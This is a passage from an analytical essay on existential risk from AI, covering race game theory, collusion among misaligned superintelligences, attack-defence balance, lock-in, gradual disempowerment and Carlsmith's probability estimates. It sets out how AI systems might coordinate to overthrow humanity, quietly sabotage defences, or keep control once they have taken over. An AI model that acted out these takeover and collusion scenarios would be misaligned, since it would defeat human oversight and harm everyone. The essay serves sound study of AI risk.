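The projects also won't be equally careful. If nine of them each have a 1 per cent chance of failure and the tenth has a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 36 per cent. Making the nine careful projects perfectly safe would reduce it only to 30 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have afforded to train a leading model, so the number relevant to this risk is much smaller.

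The problem remains even if every developer has good intentions. If ten responsible developers disagree about whether a system is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger will release it first. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

### One training run, many copies

A company with a million employees can expect some of them to be dishonest, but it can also expect honest colleagues to notice and report them. If each employee has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, about 950,000 will be honest. A company that runs a million copies of one AI model doesn't have this protection, because the copies all share the same values. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of having the wrong values, there is a 5 per cent chance that every copy has them.

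The premises are that copies of a model inherit their goals from the same training run, and that those goals lead them to behave alike wherever they work. The first is nearly true by definition. The second is less certain, because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and situation. Most of the agents in OpenAI's July experiments never joined the unauthorised message board. They ran on several models and had different tasks, but the episode suggests that copies of one model wouldn't necessarily all join a plot.

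This argument explains how one mistake in training can produce a large and possibly united group of misaligned systems, but it doesn't show that the group could defeat everyone else.

### The pressure to hurry

Competition could also make each project more likely to produce a misaligned AI. This argument assumes that precautions take time, that developers think finishing second would be very bad for them, and that nobody can make them all slow down. A developer that would prefer to be careful may then skip precautions because it expects its rivals to do so.

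Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison between the AI race and the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", used by people who would rather have risked nuclear war than lose to the Soviet Union. Officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. Several researchers have tried to work out when such choices would be rational.

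### A race between many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

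If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses the same safety level in equilibrium, and the result is:

probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en

Suppose μ is 1, so that dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

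More teams make the race more dangerous because the extra risk a team takes matters only if that team wins. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win, so each expects less harm from cutting corners on safety.

The risk is usually higher when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. In the last case, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second team, so close races are the most dangerous.

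The model's weakest assumption is that the race ends with the first AI and only the winner's precautions count. This builds the first-winner argument into the model. It also means that extra teams increase the risk only by making one another hurry, whereas in the ten-project calculation each extra project added another chance of failure.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a large lead, which it could then use to work on safety. In the model, a leader who knows it is far ahead takes more precautions, which partly supports his argument. But Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the American government would consider safety an important goal. An attempt to build the lead might also persuade China to race.

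### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players, such as the United States and China, deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The AI is aligned with probability π. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and a catastrophe costs each player D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

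Suppose π is 0.8, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −200. Each player expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if the other deploys first, so each tries to go first. Tan calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region".

A worse catastrophe doesn't deter either player from leading, because the expected loss is the same whether they lead or follow. If the damage D rises to 10,000, the payoff falls to −1,930 for leading and −2,000 for following, so leading is still better by 70.

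It can even encourage a player that believes its own AI is safer. In the original example, if a player thinks its rival's AI has only a 70 per cent chance of being aligned, the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170, and a larger D would increase it further. Tan finds this reasoning in how the heads of several leading AI companies have justified taking part in the race.

One remedy Tan proposes is sharing the prize. In this example, the follower would need about 49 per cent of it for the players to wait as long as is best for them jointly.

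I doubt this model's central comparison because it assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will. If neither deploys, both receive zero, which is better than −130 or −200. Suppose that a player who deploys is certain to lead, and a player who waits thinks its rival will also wait with probability q. Waiting is then worth −200(1 − q), which is better than the −130 from deploying if q is more than 35 per cent. If D is 10,000, q needs to be only 3.5 per cent. So a worse catastrophe does favour restraint when both players can choose to wait.

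Tan says the model describes a race already under way, and contrasts it with a RAND study in which cooperation can be stable if the risk is large enough. Not everyone agrees that the United States and China are in such a race. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

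### When states would prefer to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for the sake of safety. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with zero for a winner that paused. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C.

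For two equally capable states, with W equal to 1 and fairly little technological uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the result depends on trust.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

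Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Most people would surely consider human extinction more than nine times as bad as winning is good, but their conclusion depends on what governments believe. The paper cites polls, expert warnings and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm of such an outcome is rising. But these are weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought it was about to win.

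A larger problem is the assumption that pausing removes all the risk. A pausing state in this model can still build superintelligence and win, so "pausing" means building it more slowly and with perfect safety, which nobody currently knows how to do. Each state also makes only one decision in the model, so it can't respond when it discovers that the other has cheated.

### Whether other AI systems would stop it

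The main objection to the argument that one misaligned project could be enough is that a misaligned system would face other AI systems about as strong as itself. Aligned systems would look for it and help people contain it. Rival systems that aren't aligned might do the same, since they would lose out if it took over.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with quietly spreading biological weapons. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI could become this powerful so soon, but objects that the scenario improves the attacker's technology while barely improving everyone else's defences. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in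 buildings.

Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce spread 18-fold. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so this would cut the number to one or less, and outbreaks would die out. At the lower end of his overall range, a 10-fold reduction, measles could still spread.

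He expects similar progress elsewhere. Software developers could use AI to find security flaws before releasing a program, and people could have personal AI systems that warn them about manipulation. These defences wouldn't need to be perfect, because an AI that already had a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail at least partly.

Buterin names three conditions for defence to work. The attacker must not control the local authorities responsible for physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. In Cotra's account of a takeover, all three are at risk because companies and governments come to depend on the misaligned system before they know it is dangerous.

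### Attack and defence

Critics and supporters of *AI 2027* disagree partly about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves the answer uncertain but identifies a disadvantage for defenders. An attacking AI can break the law, while a defensive AI run by a company usually can't legally shut down a hostile system on someone else's servers. However, the defender can more easily get money, staff and help from the authorities.

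The essay also argues that an attacker needs to win in only one area if winning there is enough for a takeover. If defenders have a 90 per cent chance of holding each of four such areas, they have only a 66 per cent chance of holding them all. But defenders have the advantage when a takeover requires several steps, because they need to stop only one. If an attacker must escape, gather money, recruit helpers and build weapons, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance of stopping each step, the attacker succeeds only about 6 per cent of the time. Biological weapons may be closer to the first case, and the slow takeovers that Karnofsky and Cotra describe are closer to the second.

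Defences also have to exist before the attack. Yudkowsky, replying to Kokotajlo's post, asks why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by chatbots. His example shows that people often don't build a defence even when the technology allows it.

### How far behind the defenders are

Kokotajlo thinks that aligned systems six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making a system safe would set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, thinks six months might not matter much, because he expects both an AI takeover and the construction of physical defences to take years.

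The disagreement is largely about the speed of takeoff. If capability doubles every month, a project with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every six months, the project is only twice as capable, and Davidson's view is much more plausible.

The defenders may also have to rely on systems that secretly side with the attacker. Demski points out that in the scenario Buterin criticises, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could do poor work on any defence that threatened its plans. Davidson replies that a company could ask human experts to list promising defences independently, and become suspicious if the AI missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubts the staff would agree on whether an omission was evidence of treachery or an ordinary difference of opinion. The dispute matters because Buterin's argument requires at least one strong defender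 that people can trust, or several strong systems that don't trust one another.

### Deals between AI systems

*High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a way to benefit from AI systems even if none is safe on its own. An eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company could ask the candidates to evaluate one another. Similarly, people could use AI systems to criticise and supervise other AI systems.

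This fails if the candidates agree to cheat the child and share the money. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden argues that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gain. They could do this even with different goals, as long as each expected to do better by sharing the world than by exposing the others.

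Another participant, GideonF, replies that one of the systems might do better by siding with people. Suppose three AI systems could each get a third of the world's resources by working together, while people offered one of them 80 per cent to help defeat the other two. It should accept if it thinks it has more than about a 42 per cent chance of winning and receiving its share. But once it had won, it might take the remaining 20 per cent as well. Thane Ruthenis objects that people couldn't enforce such a deal with a superintelligence, or trust any tools it gave them to check that it would keep its word.

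These objections are strongest when the AI systems are far more capable than people. With weaker systems, people can still check evidence, reward a system that reports a plot, and retrain the others. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that collusion becomes harder as more systems take part and as their knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. Copies of one model that all do the same job are therefore poorly suited to monitoring one another. OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission in July, but nobody had assigned any of them to expose the others.

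### One project or many

Governments could try to end the race by merging the leading projects into one. A single project would have less reason to hurry, and there would be fewer teams that could make a careless mistake. But if its AI were misaligned, no other project would have a comparable system to detect or contain it. Buterin opposes building a single dominant AI for this reason.

The risk from having several projects depends heavily on how often the others can contain a failure. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that ten independent projects each have a 5 per cent chance of failure, and that each failure is equally likely to be contained. If the other projects contain half of all failures, the chance of a catastrophe is about 22 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single project. They would have to contain about 90 per cent of failures to make ten projects as safe as one.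 If a lack of outside scrutiny doubled the single project's risk to 10 per cent, containing about 79 per cent would be enough. If competition instead doubled the risk for each of the ten, and the single project's risk stayed at 5 per cent, they would have to contain about 95 per cent.

However, a merger might not end the race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines proposals to centralise development in the West, which would still leave competition with China. Teams inside the project might also race one another. Rivalry also has some benefits, since it gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems. Forethought is very unsure whether centralising would be good overall, but tentatively opposes it because it would concentrate power. Even if the AI were perfectly obedient, whoever controlled the project might misuse it.

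An international monopoly would deal with the race between countries, but it faces many of the obstacles that defeated the American plan for atomic energy in 1946. Rendall and colleagues think that countries might collaborate on safety research even if more ambitious plans fail. Such collaboration would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. It would also lead more projects to rely on the same safety methods, so a mistake in those methods could affect all of them at once.

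## What would make the harm permanent

Losing control of the world would not be an existential catastrophe if people could later win it back. Germany conquered France in 1940, and Allied armies drove the Germans out four years later. After a takeover of the whole world, no free country would be left to send an army. But conquered people sometimes free themselves, so step 6 of the argument also needs a reason why humanity never would.

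The harm could be permanent in three ways. Humanity could go extinct, leaving nobody to recover. People could survive but lose control of their future to AI systems that kept them from regaining it. Or the world could be locked into a bad future by institutions that nobody living under them could change. The last two outcomes often overlap, but a human dictator could also use obedient AI to lock in a bad future.

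### Catastrophe and permanent catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the chance of a disaster from the chance that its effects last for ever. They consider three endpoints: extinction, the permanent loss of the capacity to rebuild civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. The probability of reaching at least one is:

p<sub>existential</sub> = p<sub>cat</sub> × (1 − Q<sub>cat</sub>) + P(endpoint without catastrophe)

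Here p<sub>cat</sub> is the probability that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q<sub>cat</sub> is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints if one occurs. The last term covers cases in which humanity reaches an endpoint without such a catastrophe, for example by slowly losing control.

Sienicki and Sienicki assign no numbers, but if, for example, p<sub>cat</sub> were 10 per cent, Q<sub>cat</sub> 80 per cent and the last term 1 per cent, the total would be 3 per cent. The formula is true whatever the numbers are, so it can't show whether the risk is high or low. But it does show that evidence about p<sub>cat</sub>, such as a damaging cyberattack, is not by itself evidence about Q<sub>cat</sub>.

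It also helps in judging safety measures. In the same example, the 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe consists of an 8 per cent chance of one that people recover from and a 2 per cent chance of a permanent one. Suppose a measure reduces the first to 3 per cent and the second to 1.5 per cent. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe, if one happens, falls from 80 to 67 per cent, because the measure mostly prevents the milder ones. But the measure is still worth having, because it makes a permanent catastrophe less likely.

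Sienicki and Sienicki add that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove a loss is permanent. Greece lost writing for about four centuries after its Bronze Age palaces fell, and then adopted a new alphabet.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 project he proposed at RAND to work out how AI could cause human extinction. He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

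They concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.

Disease is a plausible extinction threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team thought engineered pathogens might be deadlier, but to cause extinction an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

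Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move, as far as the poles if necessary. A deliberate industrial effort to heat the planet much further could leave nowhere habitable, but the effort would have to escape international monitoring.

According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it did four things. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

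The first requirement is doubtful as a general rule, because an AI that kept turning farmland into factories might kill everyone without aiming to. The study looked at three familiar dangers, so it is much stronger evidence about those than about any new ones a superintelligence might invent.

The other requirements are hard to meet for an AI acting in secret against working governments, but much easier for one that has already taken over, since it would control the physical systems, could run without human help and would have little need to hide. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that such an AI would be in no hurry. Isolated communities might survive an epidemic, but they would also have to survive everything else the AI did for as long as it stayed in control. Human survival after a takeover would therefore depend mostly on what the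 AI wanted.

### Whether it would want to

The usual reason to expect human extinction is that an AI would compete with people for resources. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could use even the atoms in people's bodies. People also occupy land, burn fuel and need clean air and water, all of which could get in the way if the AI's building programme were large enough.

Bales (2025) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that whether the harm would be permanent depends on how broad the AI's goals are in time and scale. A system with narrow goals has no use for all of the planet's resources, although a great many such systems might together exhaust them. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have goals so broad that no amount of resources would satisfy them.

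Countries often buy what they want from their neighbours because a war would cost more, and an AI might hire people rather than harm them for the same reason. But Bales points out that an AI far more capable than people would have little to gain from their work and little to fear from their anger. It would have less reason to control them, but also less reason to avoid harming them, and it would still compete with them for resources.

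A second reason is that an AI might care about people slightly. If it had spread through the solar system and could collect the rest of the Sun's light, it could spare them by giving up only the light that reaches Earth, about one part in 2.2 billion. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replied that someone with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77, though that is the same share of his fortune.

Yudkowsky's reply works if the AI doesn't care about people at all, but it is weaker if the AI cares a little, since some rich people do give strangers $77. Developers already train language models to be considerate, so it is fairly plausible that an AI would care a little about people.

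However, sparing people would slow the AI down most at the start, because its first factories would be on Earth and building them without ruining the planet could delay everything else. A little concern for people may also not be enough to protect them. Most people would be sorry to see orangutans die out, but companies still clear the forests they live in. And an AI that had just taken control of the world against people's wishes would already have shown that it didn't care about them very much.

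### Steal, tax or trade

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks how a superintelligence would treat people if it did not care about them. In his example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He considers four cases, each worse for people than the last.

In the first case, governments can still punish the AI. It would rather steal zinc, but it buys it if it expects to be punished for stealing. The threat is credible only if punishing the AI would harm people less than letting it get away with the theft. Suppose letting it get away with the theft would do them 10 units of harm. If punishing it would do 4, they will punish it, so it buys the zinc, but if punishing it would do 15, they won't, so it steals.

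In the second case, no government can punish the AI, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI can steal everything now or skim off a smaller share in every period. It does better by skimming if:

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

S is what the AI gets by stealing everything once, T is what it gets each period by skimming, and s is what it gets each later period if people have left. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 20, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 0.75.

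In the third case, people have nowhere to go. The same formula applies, with a tax in place of skimming, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep producing. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory gains from its prosperity and so takes less than a passing bandit would.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in what people produce later. People respond by producing only what they need to live, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay for it in advance. It will do so if:

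β ≥ I / E

E is the zinc's value to the AI minus its price, I is what the AI could gain by ignoring people and doing something else, and β is the fraction of a gain's value that remains for the AI after the wait for delivery. If E is 10 and I is 8, the AI pays as long as β is at least 0.8. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future. He therefore warns that training AI systems to have short-term goals could backfire. Such goals give a system less reason to seek power, but more reason to plunder if it has power anyway.

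The model leaves out the possibility that the AI would replace people. Suppose that it collects a tax of 40 in each period, but that its own machines would produce 60 from the same mines, after a single outlay of 200 to clear people away and build the machines. The extra 20 per period is worth 20/(1 − δ) in total. This comes to 80 when δ is 0.75, which is less than the outlay, but to 400 when δ is 0.95, which makes replacing people worthwhile. Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but it can give the AI a reason to get rid of them once replacement is possible.

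Thompson has a partial answer. Even if the AI were better than people at everything, it might gain by leaving the zinc to them and spending its time on more valuable work. This is the principle of comparative advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that a worker produces enough to cover the cost of keeping him alive. The United States had more than 20 million horses in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but tractors made their work worth less than the cost of their feed and pasture.

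Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people might pay it to stop. They would need to own something it wanted and couldn't take.

His argument is therefore strongest for the period when AI still depends on human work. His better outcomes are also better only compared with total plunder. People who paid tax forever to a ruler they couldn't remove would have survived but lost control of their future.

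### Survival without power

Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means people can't build decent lives, perhaps because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means humanity has no say in how civilisation develops. The taxpayers in Thompson's third case would suffer domination and disenfranchisement, but they might live comfortably.

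This makes it harder to say whether permanent disempowerment is always an existential catastrophe. Bales mostly leaves open how bad each kind would be, but says that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. He also describes a future in which people keep Earth and run it well, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. The AIs might leave Earth alone because they cared about people a little, or because people had weapons and seizing it would not be worth the losses.

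Carlsmith suggests one simple test, which counts a catastrophe as existential if the best future still open to humanity is worth only a small fraction of the best future open before. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if a future's value grows in proportion to the number of stars people can settle, humanity would lose almost everything by keeping only the Sun. Very little would be lost if what matters is that people have good lives and govern themselves. The AI systems' own civilisation could also be good, in which case the loss to people might not be a loss overall.

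Carlsmith does not settle which measure is right. An estimate of the risk of "permanent disempowerment" therefore isn't automatically an estimate of existential risk.

Benjamin Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) gives three reasons why people who lost power to AI might never regain it. The AI systems in control would have to decide to give it back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And AI would be part of so many institutions that removing it would be very costly and complicated.

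Some of these obstacles would last longer than others. People can relearn skills, and later generations may accept a sacrifice that earlier ones refused. But neither will help if the AI systems refuse to give up control and are strong enough to keep it. For the loss to be permanent, the systems would also have to stay in control indefinitely, which no human government has done.

### Institutions that never change

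Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, officials lose faith in him, soldiers refuse to shoot or a foreign army invades. General Franco ruled Spain for 36 years after winning the civil war, and Spain held free elections less than two years after his death.

In their 2022 report *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could remove most of these sources of change. AI systems don't grow old. An institution could store an exact record of its goals, along with copies of an AI that understood them. If a dispute arose centuries later about what those goals required, the institution could restart an original copy and ask it. Loyal AI systems could also do the work of the police and army. Finnveden and his colleagues concluded that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless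 an outside force, such as an alien civilisation, stopped it.

Preserving the record is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in any year, so that a single copy would last about a million years on average. If the institution kept three copies and corrected them every year by majority vote, an error would survive only if two copies failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 330 billion years. A record with a billion digits would need more copies. With seven, the first lasting error would appear after about 29 trillion years on average. This assumes the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that no single fire or war could destroy several at once.

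Even a perfect record of an institution's goals doesn't guarantee that the institution will keep following them. Someone has to apply the old goals to situations the founders never imagined, and an original copy of the AI might understand a distant future poorly. The founders would also need AI systems that reliably shared their goals, and nobody yet knows how to build those. A misaligned AI that had taken over could preserve its own goals more easily, by copying itself exactly. It would face the alignment problem only when building a more capable successor.

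Lock-in isn't always bad, since people might use it to protect basic rights. But it would also preserve mistakes. If the governments of 1750 had been able to make their laws permanent, slavery would still be legal in much of the world.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that some changes, such as institutions enforced by AGI, could last as long as the effects of extinction. It rejects some writers' view that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. Neither a dissatisfied neighbour nor a stronger newcomer could then force them out, as the Allies forced Germany out of France in 1944. But nobody knows whether defence would have this advantage between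 the stars, and a settled galaxy with many independent owners would be less uniform than a single world government.

### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control without any system seizing it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, "decisive". In the "accumulative" type, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, build on one another and weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Bales has proposed a similar model, which he calls a polycrisis. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth do more damage together than separately.

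Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse. Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* traces the idea to a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, in which humanity goes "out with a whimper" because human reasoning can no longer compete with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the main statement of the idea. According to *Literature Review*, a reader's summary, the paper argues that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI can do the work, this dependence disappears, and so does much of the reason to treat people well.

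Oil states are a useful comparison. A government that lives on oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens, and many political scientists think this helps explain why such governments often ignore their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on taxing people's work, though Norway still needs people to staff its offices, courts and army.

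RAND describes how the loss could happen inside a single institution. Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon used social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to model groups in which AI plays a growing part. People may drop out of a decision, AI systems may in effect become voting members, or AI may choose which options people see.

For example, on a board of nine that decides by majority, five humans can pass anything they all agree on even if the other four members are AIs, but if a fifth AI replaces one of the humans, the four humans left can't pass anything without AI support. An AI with no vote could have as much influence if it reduced a hundred possible plans to three before the board met. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of the three mechanisms because the board wouldn't know which plans it had missed.

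### What the slow path needs

Fenwick (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment*, says that the slow path could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from scheming or seeking power. Every system might do exactly what its owner asked, and no project needs a decisive advantage for the process to begin. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. So each hands a little more control to AI, although all of them might prefer a world in which nobody did.

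But if the AI systems still did what people asked, people could ask for their power back. They could also ask for warnings and for help relearning lost skills and agreeing on limits with their competitors. Aligned AI would therefore make the slow path easier to reverse. Like retired people who live on investments, the ordinary owners of AI companies might also keep their influence for as long as governments respected their property.

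The loss would be permanent only if something defeated every later attempt to undo it. That might be AI systems that had come to pursue their own goals, or a small group of people whose obedient AI systems protected their position. It might also be competition between countries, if any country that returned decisions to people quickly fell under the control of one that didn't. The last two don't require misaligned AI. But in all three cases, whatever blocked the attempts would have to be stronger than everyone who wanted change. So the slow path can begin without a decisive advantage, but it can't become permanent unless some people or AI systems end up with something close to one.

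In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, Kasirzadeh's accumulative type belongs mainly in the first term, because it ends in a collapse. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the second term, so an estimate based only on disasters will leave it out.

A slow loss of control gives people much more time to respond than a sudden takeover, but they might not notice it, since each step could be reasonable and even pleasant. RAND suggests measuring how often people overrule AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI makes. Its researchers are developing "agency audits" to estimate how each new model would affect human decision-making. If people overruled AI less often, though, that wouldn't necessarily mean they were losing control, because the same thing would happen if its advice had improved.

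## How probable the whole chain is

The argument holds only if every step is true, so it is less probable than its least probable step. Carlsmith's 2021 report is the best-known attempt to estimate the overall probability.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's premises describe much the same process as the six-step chain but divide it differently. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and all the premises concern the period up to 2070.

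| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
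| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do severe harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

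Carlsmith thought things would probably go well at some steps in the chain. He thought safe systems would probably not be much harder to build than dangerous ones. He also thought that even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, people would probably stop them before losing control for good.

### How the result moves

Doubling the probability of any one premise doubles the result, if the others stay the same. The table shows how several changes affect the 5.1 per cent figure.

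| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| Premises 1 and 2 become certain | 9.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premise 5 falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Premises 3, 4 and 5 are each 90% | 36% |
| Premises 3, 4 and 5 are each 10% | 0.05% |

In 2021, people could reasonably doubt that anyone would build such systems by 2070. That is harder to doubt now, after a year in which AI agents organised an attack on an outside company and AI sped up AI research. Someone who now considers the first two premises nearly certain should raise their estimate for the whole chain from about 5 per cent to about 10 per cent, even if they have learned nothing new about how hard alignment is.

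The larger disagreements concern the middle premises. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers of his report for their own probabilities. Soares's came to more than 77 per cent, Tarsney's to 3.5 per cent and Thorstad's to 0.00002 per cent, so the highest figure is almost four million times the lowest.

### What multiplying can hide

Multiplying the premises' probabilities works only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Carlsmith's are, but it is easy to forget this when choosing numbers. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong if takeoff is fast and a 10 per cent chance if it is slow. If fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, each has a 50 per cent chance overall. Multiplying these chances as if they were independent gives 12.5 per cent, but the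 correct answer is 36.5 per cent, because a fast takeoff makes all three likely at once.

Dependence between the premises can also lower the risk. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 might frighten governments into shutting down the systems responsible, which could prevent the disempowerment in premise 5.

Dividing an argument into more steps also tends to make it look less probable, because most people are reluctant to call anything 99 per cent likely. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give only 35 per cent overall. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith wrote an appendix to guard against problems with multi-step arguments. But people can misuse the name to dismiss any argument with many steps, and some plans do fail because they need ten things to go right.

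Finally, the product gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe. If there were a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by other routes whenever Carlsmith's did not cause one, the total would be about 10 per cent. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* proposes starting from the total. An estimator first asks how likely any AGI-related catastrophe is, then what share of these would involve losing control of AI, and then what share of those would be unrecoverable. Answers of 30, 40 and 50 per cent, for example, would give 6 per cent. Estimators must then compare loss of control with other AI disasters, because the shares have to add up to 100 per cent.

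### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the question in their paper "AI Survival Stories". They ask how humanity could avoid destruction by AI, and find four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it so.
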